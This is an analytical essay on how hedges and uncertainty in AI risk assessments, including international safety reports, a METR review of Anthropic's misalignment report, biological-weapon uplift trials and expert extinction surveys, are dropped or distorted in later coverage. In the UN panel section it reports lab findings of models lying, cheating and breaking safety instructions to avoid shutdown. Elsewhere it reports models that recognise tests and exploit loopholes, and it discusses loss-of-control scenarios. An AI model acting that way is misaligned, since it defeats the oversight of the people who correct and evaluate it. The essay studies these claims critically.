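*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses words such as "likely" and "plausible", but its front matter and introduction give no probability ranges for them and no confidence scale. It also conveys uncertainty through scenarios from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), forecasts from a specialist institute and, in each section, a discussion of evidence gaps.

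Without a scale, policymakers can learn very little from some sentences. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that AI progress will slow or plateau by 2030, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. Those outcomes cover almost everything that could happen. Their wording is honest, but a finance ministry planning for 2030 would need to know which outcome they thought most probable.

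They are more informative about the quality of the evidence. The introduction separates risks with "robust empirical evidence", such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks known mainly through modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. This distinction partly serves as a confidence rating, though it applies to whole groups of risks rather than individual findings.

Bengio and colleagues' section on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Expert opinion on how likely this is "varies greatly". Some experts consider human extinction plausible. Others think such catastrophes are implausible, because they expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations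 about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. An official can therefore ask each side which of these expectations it rejects. The section does not include how many experts hold each view or what probabilities they have in mind.

The same paragraph, however, describes loss of control as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". An official who copied only that phrase into a memo would report that experts don't know how likely it is, when some are fairly sure and disagree with each other.

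The executive summary leaves out both the disagreement and the possibility of extinction. It keeps the reassurance that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" and the warning that they are improving in relevant areas. Worried and sceptical readers could both object to what was cut. Lack of space doesn't fully explain the omissions, because the same summary describes both sides of economists' disagreement about AI and jobs.

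Secondary accounts changed the hedges in different directions. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, a legal summary, restored a point the executive summary had dropped, that experts' views on loss of control "vary widely". But it also presented things researchers have observed as mere possibilities. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems "sometimes exhibit" failures such as fabricating information, and that they "show early signs" of abilities relevant to loss of control. In the legal summary, systems "may exhibit" the failures and "may show" the early signs. This mild discounting probably reflects professional caution.

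Computer Weekly kept two important caveats, that AI systems cannot yet cause a loss of control and that there is too little evidence to tell when or how they might. But it misstated a cause, an error that a check for missing hedges alone would not have found. It attributed the danger that harmful abilities could go undetected to agents acting autonomously, whereas the executive summary attributes it to models that recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

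The headline of heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* called existing safety practices "insufficient". That is a fair description of the present, since Bengio and colleagues write that technical safeguards have "significant limitations", but they also write that the safeguards are improving.

Two ministers who introduced the report described its evidence very differently. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, promised "a strong scientific evidence-base to take the right decisions today", according to the launch release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword of "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". Vaishnaw's description is much closer to what the report says about loss of control, where it finds the evidence insufficient to determine whether the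 current behaviour of AI systems would grow into a serious danger. Narayan's description suits better-documented harms such as AI-generated sexual images and fraud, although the report lacks systematic data on how common even those are.

### How one claim lost its laboratory

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the work of 40 scientists and other experts, whose mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. Neither its executive summary nor its statement of purpose contains a likelihood scale. According to a disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus" and no member is expected to endorse every point. This warning is useful, but it doesn't show readers which points are disputed. The CIA's white paper on Iraq posed the same difficulty when it attributed a view to "most intelligence specialists".

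The panel does report some conflicting findings, but it can read too much into them. It contrasts a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in AI-exposed jobs with Danish data showing almost no effect, and takes the difference as evidence that institutions matter. But Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from both countries that found no relationship between AI and overall employment. The difference may therefore come from comparing young workers in exposed jobs with a broader workforce.

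The claim that AI systems misbehave to avoid being shut down shows how a condition can disappear even within a single document.

| Where the claim appears | What it consists of | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | Systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down | "In laboratory settings" |
| Section 2.1 | Models were "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down" | None |
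| Bengio's statement at the launch | "Growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour" | None |
| UN News' list of warnings | Evidence is accumulating that agents already violate instructions | None, and no mention of shutdown |

Here the summary has the caveat and the full text lacks it, the reverse of what usually happens. A journalist who skipped the summary and quoted section 2.1 word for word would still overstate the finding. The surrounding sentences make this worse, because the panel has just written that deception is "increasingly observed in practice". Many readers would take "in practice" to mean in everyday use, though it could also mean in experiments rather than in theory. The claim itself also changes, since a system can disobey an instruction without lying about it.

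A regulator might ask for more tests after a laboratory result, but demand a repair if a product behaved the same way. If models do behave this way outside the laboratory, the panel needed to present that evidence separately so that readers could tell which finding they were acting on.

The United Nations (2026) published statements from four people with the report on 1 July. One of them, Bengio, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Like OpenAI's "cannot rule out", this gives no probability. The panel's executive summary states that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. It warns elsewhere that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Bengio's concern about catastrophe therefore has a basis in the summary, but he applied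 the lack of a guarantee to a much worse outcome than the summary did.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, hedged his claims but described the evidence for them as stronger than it was. He said that where skills and institutions are lacking, AI "can" displace workers and widen inequality. He then described these realities as "on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel had reviewed and synthesised research, which is not the same as independently verifying it, and its example of job losses drew on studies with conflicting findings.

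The secretary-general, António Guterres, drew a political conclusion. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said, as quoted in UN News' *‘The science is here’*. That goes beyond the panel's mandate, which is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but it isn't a misreading of the report. Guterres could accept every hedge in it and still think delay would do more harm than acting too early, especially as the panel warns of an evidence dilemma, in which proof may come too late to be useful.

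Guterres's other remarks are harder to defend. He said "The science is here" and "we can no longer say we did not know." These are claims about the state of knowledge, but section 4.1 of the panel's report lists areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". If he meant only that governments now have a common scientific document, he was right, but a listener would probably have taken him to mean that the main questions were settled.

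UN News made two further changes, both small and both towards greater certainty:

- The panel forecast that AI agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". UN News dropped the condition.
- Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, had said that the risks to societies, security and the human species "are too high", just after a warning about what would happen if the world stayed on its present path. In the news story the risks were "already" too high, which makes it harder to hear her remark as part of that warning.

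The press release itself said that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI. The panel wrote in a heading that AI's abilities "are advancing faster" than people's ability to measure or govern them, which describes a lag without calling it unavoidable. The panel ended that section by calling the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

### British cyber assessments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on hacking, assesses AI using the same probability yardstick as British intelligence analysts. In its May 2025 assessment of AI and the cyber threat up to 2027, it judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of hacking operations more effective, and that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely" before 2027.

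On the yardstick, "almost certain" means at least 95% and "unlikely" means 25–35%. A minister who thought "unlikely" meant that automated attacks could be ignored could look up the word and find that the centre put the chance at roughly one in four to one in three. Bengio and colleagues write that it "remains uncertain" whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, but they give no probability range for readers to look up.

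The centre's forecast also had a date, so people can compare it with events. One outcome would show little, because an event with a 30% chance happens three times in ten. But if an agency called 100 events "unlikely" and 60 of them happened, its readers would know that something was wrong with its judgement or its vocabulary, which they can't check in this way when a claim says only "may" or "plausible".

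The centre had an easier task than the international panels. It was forecasting about two years ahead in a field where investigators can examine actual attacks. As a single agency, it could also settle its own wording, while Bengio and colleagues had to deal with comments from more than 100 experts. Its success in using the yardstick for hacking doesn't show that anyone could put a meaningful range on the probability of human extinction.

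### A review with two quotable halves

Officials also rely on outside reviews of what AI companies write about themselves. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, examined that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

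The two judgements are compatible because the first is about likelihood and the second is about confidence. But each half makes an easy quotation for someone with an interest in it. Here are two invented examples:

- A company lobbyist tells a committee, "Independent evaluators agree that the risk is low."
- A campaigner tells the same committee, "Independent evaluators found the company's safety report 'far from adequate'."

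The lobbyist left out how weak the reviewers thought the evidence was. The campaigner left out the reviewers' best guess and changed the standard by ending the quotation early. METR's researchers found the report inadequate for *confidently ruling out* misalignment, which is far harder than showing that a catastrophe is improbable.

Both speakers also omit the reason for the agreement, which may matter most to a legislator. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This reason weakens as models become more capable. A committee told in October that the risk was "low" would have no grounds to assume the same of a more capable model the following spring.

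METR's reviewers also described their review as "relatively lightweight". It rested solely on an internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments. When METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research in November, it also had extensive other non-public data. It again agreed that the risk was low, but this was a different risk and a much better-informed review. It would be wrong to say that METR has twice confirmed that Anthropic's models are safe, because each review agreed only that a particular risk was low.

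Some public commentary put the criticism first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, listed the October review under a heading that begins "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology". That emphasis fits his view that Anthropic's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate. There is no well-documented case of an official quoting only one half of the review, so the lobbyist and the campaigner are hypothetical illustrations of a risk.

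### Whether AI needs its own scale

A common scale would make these documents easier to compare, and also make it easier to combine the claims within them. Anthropic rates severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected as "very unlikely". It also considers catastrophic harm from undetected pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose a reader takes that to mean a 60% chance of preventing the harm, and assumes that every badly misaligned model would attempt something catastrophic. Then

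chance of catastrophe = chance of misalignment × 0.4.

The answer is 0–4% if "very unlikely" means 0–10%, as the climate panel defines it, and 2–8% if it means 5–20%, the American intelligence definition.

Anthropic almost certainly had much smaller numbers in mind, since a company would hardly call an 8% chance of catastrophe "low". The calculation therefore also shows why it is risky to borrow a scale made for another subject. The climate panel's lowest term covers everything from 0 to 1%, which includes both one in 150 and one in a million. That difference is enormous for a disaster that could kill millions, so AI assessments would need a scale with more steps at the bottom, or plain numbers.

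Critics of such a scale can point to weak evidence. In September, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra called the science of loss of control "nascent" and wrote that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. A range such as "5–10%" would then look scientific but be mostly personal judgement.

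The climate panel's rules partly answer this objection, because its authors rate the evidence separately and don't have to give a likelihood. Limited evidence is a reason to use likelihood terms sparingly, but it makes a confidence rating more useful. Readers might still remember a numerical likelihood and forget the confidence rating. Journalists already leave out cautions stated separately from the main claim, and even climate experts interpret "likely" differently when confidence is low.

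Cotra's argument can be used for or against a shared vocabulary. She complains that companies do not make "structured, standardized claims" that others can verify or falsify, and a shared vocabulary would help with that. But she mainly wants transparent evidence, so that safety standards don't have to depend on opaque judgement. A company could adopt an official scale in full and still keep the basis for its ratings secret. The scale might then make matters worse, because an unsupported opinion would look like an audited result.

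Another objection to scales is the speed of AI progress. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. In July, the UN panel put the doubling time at four to seven months. The statement that current systems could not cause a loss of control rested on evidence published before December 2025. By September, Cotra was describing a "recent wave of misalignment incidents", after which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety. This is a strong argument against undated ratings and slow publication, but a weaker one against scales, because an undated "could" or "current systems" goes out of date just as quickly. The British cyber centre dealt with the problem by stating the period its forecast covered.

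Disagreement is harder to accommodate than thin evidence or speed. If half a panel put the chance of losing control of AI at 1% and the other half at 60%, an agreed term such as "unlikely" would describe nobody's view. The phrase "serious possibility" had the same problem in 1951.

An assessment could avoid this by publishing the spread of its authors' estimates alongside a rating of the evidence. Likelihood terms with defined ranges would work best for narrower claims with a deadline, such as whether a given type of automated attack will occur within two years. Using both formats would look untidy, and readers might wonder why the report uses a chart for the risk of extinction but only a word for the risk of hacking. But it would prevent memo writers from turning "experts disagree" into "experts are uncertain". The UN panel could try this in its first comprehensive report, due in 2027, by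 asking its 40 members for their numbers before they negotiate the wording.

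## Studies of AI and biological weapons: one body of evidence read two ways

The danger that AI will help people make biological weapons has influenced AI policy since 2023, although the UN's scientific panel still considers it poorly understood. Researchers try to measure it as uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, usually people with only the internet, and the earliest evidence didn't have one.

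### A classroom exercise and a Senate hearing

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour investigating whether chatbots would help non-experts cause a pandemic. From the chatbots' answers, the paper concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once someone credibly identifies such agents, even to people with little or no laboratory training. An hour of conversation can't support such a certain prediction. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) later observed that showing a model can provide dangerous information does not show that it makes the information easier to get than the internet already does.

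On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a Senate subcommittee a more carefully hedged warning. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study with biosecurity experts. Amodei wrote that current models could fill in some of the hard steps in causing biological harm, "but incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated two to three years ahead and saw "a substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, models would become able to supply every missing step. He gave few details of the study and offered senators private briefings. Secrecy was sensible given the subject, but it meant the public could not check the evidence.

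Accounts of the forecast soon left out the guardrails condition. Fox News omitted it from the opening of its report but kept some uncertainty, saying that AI "could be just a few years away" from giving bad actors the capacity for such attacks. The Washington Times (2023) also opened without the condition and turned the risk into a certainty, warning that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons". Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quoted the forecast without the condition too. Its wording differs from the written testimony and presumably comes from Amodei's spoken remarks, in which case he left out the condition himself.

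The condition makes the forecast an argument for guardrails. If it is left out, the forecast sounds like a prediction that events could refute, and a sceptic could fairly ask in 2026 why the attacks had not happened. The full version is harder to refute, because guardrails might have prevented them.

Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) shows that senators of both parties took up the warning. Three months later, President Biden issued an executive order on AI. The order required companies to test their most advanced systems for this danger and report the results to the government, according to *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND. Amodei had recommended mandatory testing, but the timing alone doesn't show that he influenced the order.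 California's later bills on advanced AI also addressed the risk of AI helping with biological weapons.

No bill appears to cite the MIT exercise or the trials that followed it. Most traceable citations are in other research. Mouton and colleagues cited the MIT paper and Amodei's testimony as examples of the concern. They also cited an essay by the computer scientist Andrew Ng that called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped".

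### Two trials without a significant difference

Mouton and colleagues had twelve teams of three researchers play attackers and gave them seven weeks to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. The average was 3.52 for teams with only the internet and 3.30 for teams with a model.

The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The published statistics imply a standard error of roughly 0.45 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. Even with a 0.8-point improvement, the average plan would still have had serious flaws. This is moderately reassuring about the average team using those models, but it is weak evidence about an exceptional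 team.

In the report's key findings, Mouton and colleagues claimed more about the models than the comparison could support. They placed attack planning "beyond [the models'] capability frontier", but added that the study had not measured how far beyond. The finding that no plan was good enough to carry out, with or without AI, supported this claim. But they acknowledged that the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, or that the exercise itself may have prevented a workable plan. Either problem could produce a null result (no statistically significant difference) even if the models were dangerous.

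The report also notes that only 36 of 209,706 recorded terrorist attacks had used a biological weapon. It gives this share as 0.0001 percent, but the correct figure is about 0.017 percent. Such a low share is still a strong reason to think these attacks are difficult.

DailyAI summarized RAND's result as "ChatGPT isn't going to tell you anything you can't already Google", though it mentioned that RAND had not named the models it used. DailyAI also turned a comparison of written plans into a claim about all the information a chatbot can provide.

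OpenAI published its own trial the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4, then its leading model, as well as the internet. Participants had up to five hours to answer questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts by 0.88 points and of the students by 0.25. The experts used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

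Neither gain was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers use such corrections because someone who runs enough tests will find a "significant" result by luck. OpenAI had 50 possible comparisons, from five measures, five tasks and two groups. Correcting for all 50 would lower the usual p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

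OpenAI summarized its study as showing that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate the result because participants had only looked up information and hadn't created anything. Walsh reports that other critics objected to the statistical correction, which made an effect harder to find. So the same sentence could be read as too alarming or too reassuring. "At most" is its least supported part, because OpenAI admitted that its sample was only large enough to detect very large effects.

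OpenAI also simplified RAND's result, writing that RAND had "concluded that LLMs do not increase information access at this time". RAND had scored the quality of plans and found no significant difference, a result that even specialists can restate as a finding that there is no effect.

### What a null result can show

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people succeed at a task using only the internet and 10% succeed with AI. AI has doubled the success rate, and the true difference is 5 percentage points. A trial puts 100 people in each group:

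- The standard error, which is the typical amount by which luck shifts the measured difference, is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100), or about 3.7 points.
- The usual test calls a difference significant if it is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 7.3 points.
- The measured difference will vary around the true value of 5 points, and will exceed 7.3 in only about 27% of such trials.

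Nearly three out of four such trials would therefore report no significant difference even though AI had doubled the success rate.

The calculation also shows how much a null result should change an official's mind. Suppose the official initially thinks AI is equally likely to double the success rate or have no effect. If AI has no effect, 95% of trials will correctly report a null result. If AI doubles the success rate, 73% of trials with 100 people per group will still report one. After a null result, the probability of a doubling is 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.95), or about 43%, so the official's estimate should fall only slightly from 50%. A null result from a larger trial should lower it much more.

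| People in each group | Smallest significant difference | Chance of detecting the doubling | Probability of a doubling after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3 points | 27% | 43% |
| 400 | 3.6 points | 77% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 99% | 1% |

Small trials can still rule out very large effects. If AI had raised success from 5% to 40%, the trial with 100 people per group would almost certainly have detected the increase. A legislator who hears "no significant difference" should therefore ask how large a difference the study could have detected.

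The conventional threshold also suits scientific research better than safety testing, because it guards against false discoveries, while the greater concern in safety testing is missing a real danger. OpenAI noted that in its own trial, false negatives could be much more harmful than false positives. A looser threshold would miss fewer real dangers but produce more false alarms, and a regulator would have to decide how many to tolerate.

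### Precautions reported as findings

In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the threshold for these protections at significant help to people with a basic technical background in obtaining, making or deploying weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

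The evidence included a controlled trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). With groups that small, only a very large difference would be detectable.

Anthropic's published results supported both an alarming and a reassuring reading. The Stack quoted the findings that testers saw "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the process and that the new models made "critical errors" that would have stopped many attackers. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that, according to Anthropic's chief scientist, "today's newest AI models might be capable" of helping would-be terrorists. This wording kept the hedge "might", but the plural "models" was too broad for the test results, because Anthropic had released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day and judged that it did not approach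 the threshold.

A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, was also "slightly confused" about the difference between a model reaching the level and being treated as if it had.

OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biological capability without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Earlier models had been close to the "High" threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level.

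Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They saw substantial potential for it to help people who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced users back by months. Given this evidence, it was reasonable both to make the classification and to admit that nobody had shown that the model would help novices much.

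News coverage handled that admission in several ways:

- Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee's statement that "we can't say for sure" the model could enable a novice, and explained that the step was precautionary.
- Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) dropped the uncertainty from the headline but restored it in the first sentence, where the model "might" raise the risk.
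- IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reported that testing "revealed it could assist non-experts in carrying out harmful actions", which turned a precaution into a finding. It also changed the caveat. OpenAI had lacked definitive evidence of what the model could do, but in this version it lacked direct evidence that the model had already caused severe harm.
- NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the classification a significant step. It took the label to mean that OpenAI "believes there is a risk" of meaningful help to novices, which is close to the original, though "could not exclude" would have been closer.

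A dismissive reader might instead call these announcements marketing, on the theory that describing a product as dangerous advertises how powerful it is. This accusation is common in arguments about AI, but published versions aimed at these two decisions are hard to find. There is some evidence for it. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* found that the model performed similarly to earlier ones such as o3, which OpenAI had not labelled High, so the new label didn't reflect a sudden jump in ability.

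That fits OpenAI's explanation equally well, since the company had said the improvement was incremental. The safeguards also had drawbacks, as Anthropic expected its filters to block some legitimate requests and require extra computing power. A company can act out of caution and still welcome the publicity, and we can't tell from the announcements how much each motive mattered.

OpenAI used almost the same sentence for GPT-5. The sentence was still accurate, but a reader who sees nearly identical wording for successive models can't tell whether the danger is growing.

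### Novices in a laboratory

Planning exercises and expert opinions can't show whether a beginner could do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which ran without their safety filters. The rest had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus.

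Only 4 of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. A separate group of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both predictions overestimated how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them, which supports the critics who thought the fears went beyond the evidence.

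The low success rates also made the trial less able to detect an effect. The researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. By the approximation used in the invented example, a trial would have needed about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

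Other results suggested that AI helped modestly. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

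The paper also drops a hedge between its results and discussion sections. The results section describes the upper end of the interval as "likely ruling out" effects greater than 2.62-fold, while the discussion section describes it as "excluding" them. A legislator who quoted the discussion could easily present 2.6-fold as the upper limit of the danger, although the estimate is for a typical task attempted by novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the results as a worst case.

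The trial's readers disagreed about what the null result meant. Some thought it confirmed that hands-on skill is a major barrier, and others thought the models had not been good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also tests models for OpenAI. They examined one task in which participants had to choose the right materials before doing any laboratory work.

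In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct materials, but only 12 (21%) completed the task. This made it look as if most had failed at the physical work. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that they used those. Only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method, and the same 12 people made up 41% of that group.

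Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice at this stage, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is good evidence that a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle, but only a new trial could show whether newer models would produce a large uplift. The 29 may have been unusually careful people who would have done well anyway, and there is no figure from the group without AI to compare with the 41%.

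The trial is also the closest thing to a test of Amodei's forecast, because it ran two years after his testimony and used models without their safety filters. Those models had not filled in all the missing pieces for novices. But he had allowed up to three years and described a substantial risk rather than a certainty, so one trial at the early end of his range can't refute his forecast. Anyone who remembered the claim as "AI will give terrorists biological weapons" would judge it much more harshly.

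### The dispute over proof

Critics can make a strong case that the early claims went further than their evidence supported. The MIT exercise lasted an hour and had no comparison group, and Anthropic's 2023 study was largely secret. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that a confident answer needs both a sound account of how AI would increase the danger and a robust way of testing that account, and finds that existing research is at an early stage. High scores on written tests aren't conclusive evidence either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of relevant biology. Most of the novices in the laboratory failed even though they had access to models that did very well on such tests.

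Defenders of precaution reply that the critics want proof no ethical study could provide, since nobody can recruit volunteers to build a real weapon. Even milder experiments carry risks, so OpenAI based each task on a different biological agent to keep participants from learning a complete process, and it limited the number of participants partly to avoid spreading dangerous knowledge. These precautions were responsible, but they reduced the trial's statistical power. Because such safety measures make a null result more likely, a policymaker who insists on statistical significance before acting will tend to wait even if the danger is real.

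OpenAI made a related argument in a post on its biology safeguards, writing that it isn't "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection is enough. This is a good reason to act on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't show how probable the danger is or how much protection is justified.

The reply also doesn't excuse every weakness in the early work. Comparison groups and published methods are ethical, and Hong and colleagues showed that researchers can study the physical work using harmless substitutes. A trial five times the size would be expensive, but it wouldn't require anyone to make a weapon. However, no trial can safely reproduce the whole process, including obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and avoiding the police, so critics and defenders both have to rely on judgement about those steps.

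Readers of the evidence disagree sharply about how much protection inexperience provides. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If this is right, a trial of a more demanding procedure could make the danger look smaller than it is. But most of the novices in the trial failed with or without AI, so practical difficulty still deserves some weight.

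Companies can also look for misuse among their own users. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The word "possible" in that headline kept the uncertainty. A day later, the headline of Bettelheim and Owens (2026), *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, treated the increase in danger as established.

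Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counted five cases involving research that could have supported weapons development. Such research may have legitimate purposes, so "could support" describes a possible use rather than the scientists' intentions. The cases are evidence that people bring risky work to AI systems. They don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how far the same scientists would have got without Claude.

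## Extinction warnings and expert surveys in legislatures

Legislators who ask how likely AI is to kill everyone get expert judgement, because researchers can't run a trial on human extinction as they can on some of the steps in making a biological weapon. Some of the best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of their field.

### What the surveys asked

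AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and 738 (17%) responded. The main question asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. Almost half of the respondents (48%) gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero. In the questionnaire, AI Impacts warned of "substantial uncertainties" and asked only for "current best guesses".

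Smaller, randomly chosen groups also answered a more direct question. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated these questions with authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 people responded, 15% of those contacted (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

| Outcome | Median, 2022 (number answering) | Median, 2023 (number answering) |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% (559) | 5% (2,704) |
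| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% (162) | 10% (661) |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (655) |

The third row can't be more probable than the second, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. After the 2022 survey, AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or might arise because a specific story sounds more probable than a general one. The same gap appeared in the much larger 2023 samples, so chance is a poor explanation. Respondents were probably reacting in part to how the question described the danger.

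Critics also doubt that respondents are typical. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She speculates in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people keen to have their voices heard. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. People who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried activists did not produce the 5% figure, though the guesses could still be wrong. Grace also concedes that some respondents were thinking of outcomes other than literal extinction, so "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary.

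Survey results can depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a version of the second question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend, and the wording differed slightly from the question the researchers answered.

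The format of the question may matter even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events. Grace replies that nobody has replicated this result, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

### How 48% became "half of AI researchers"

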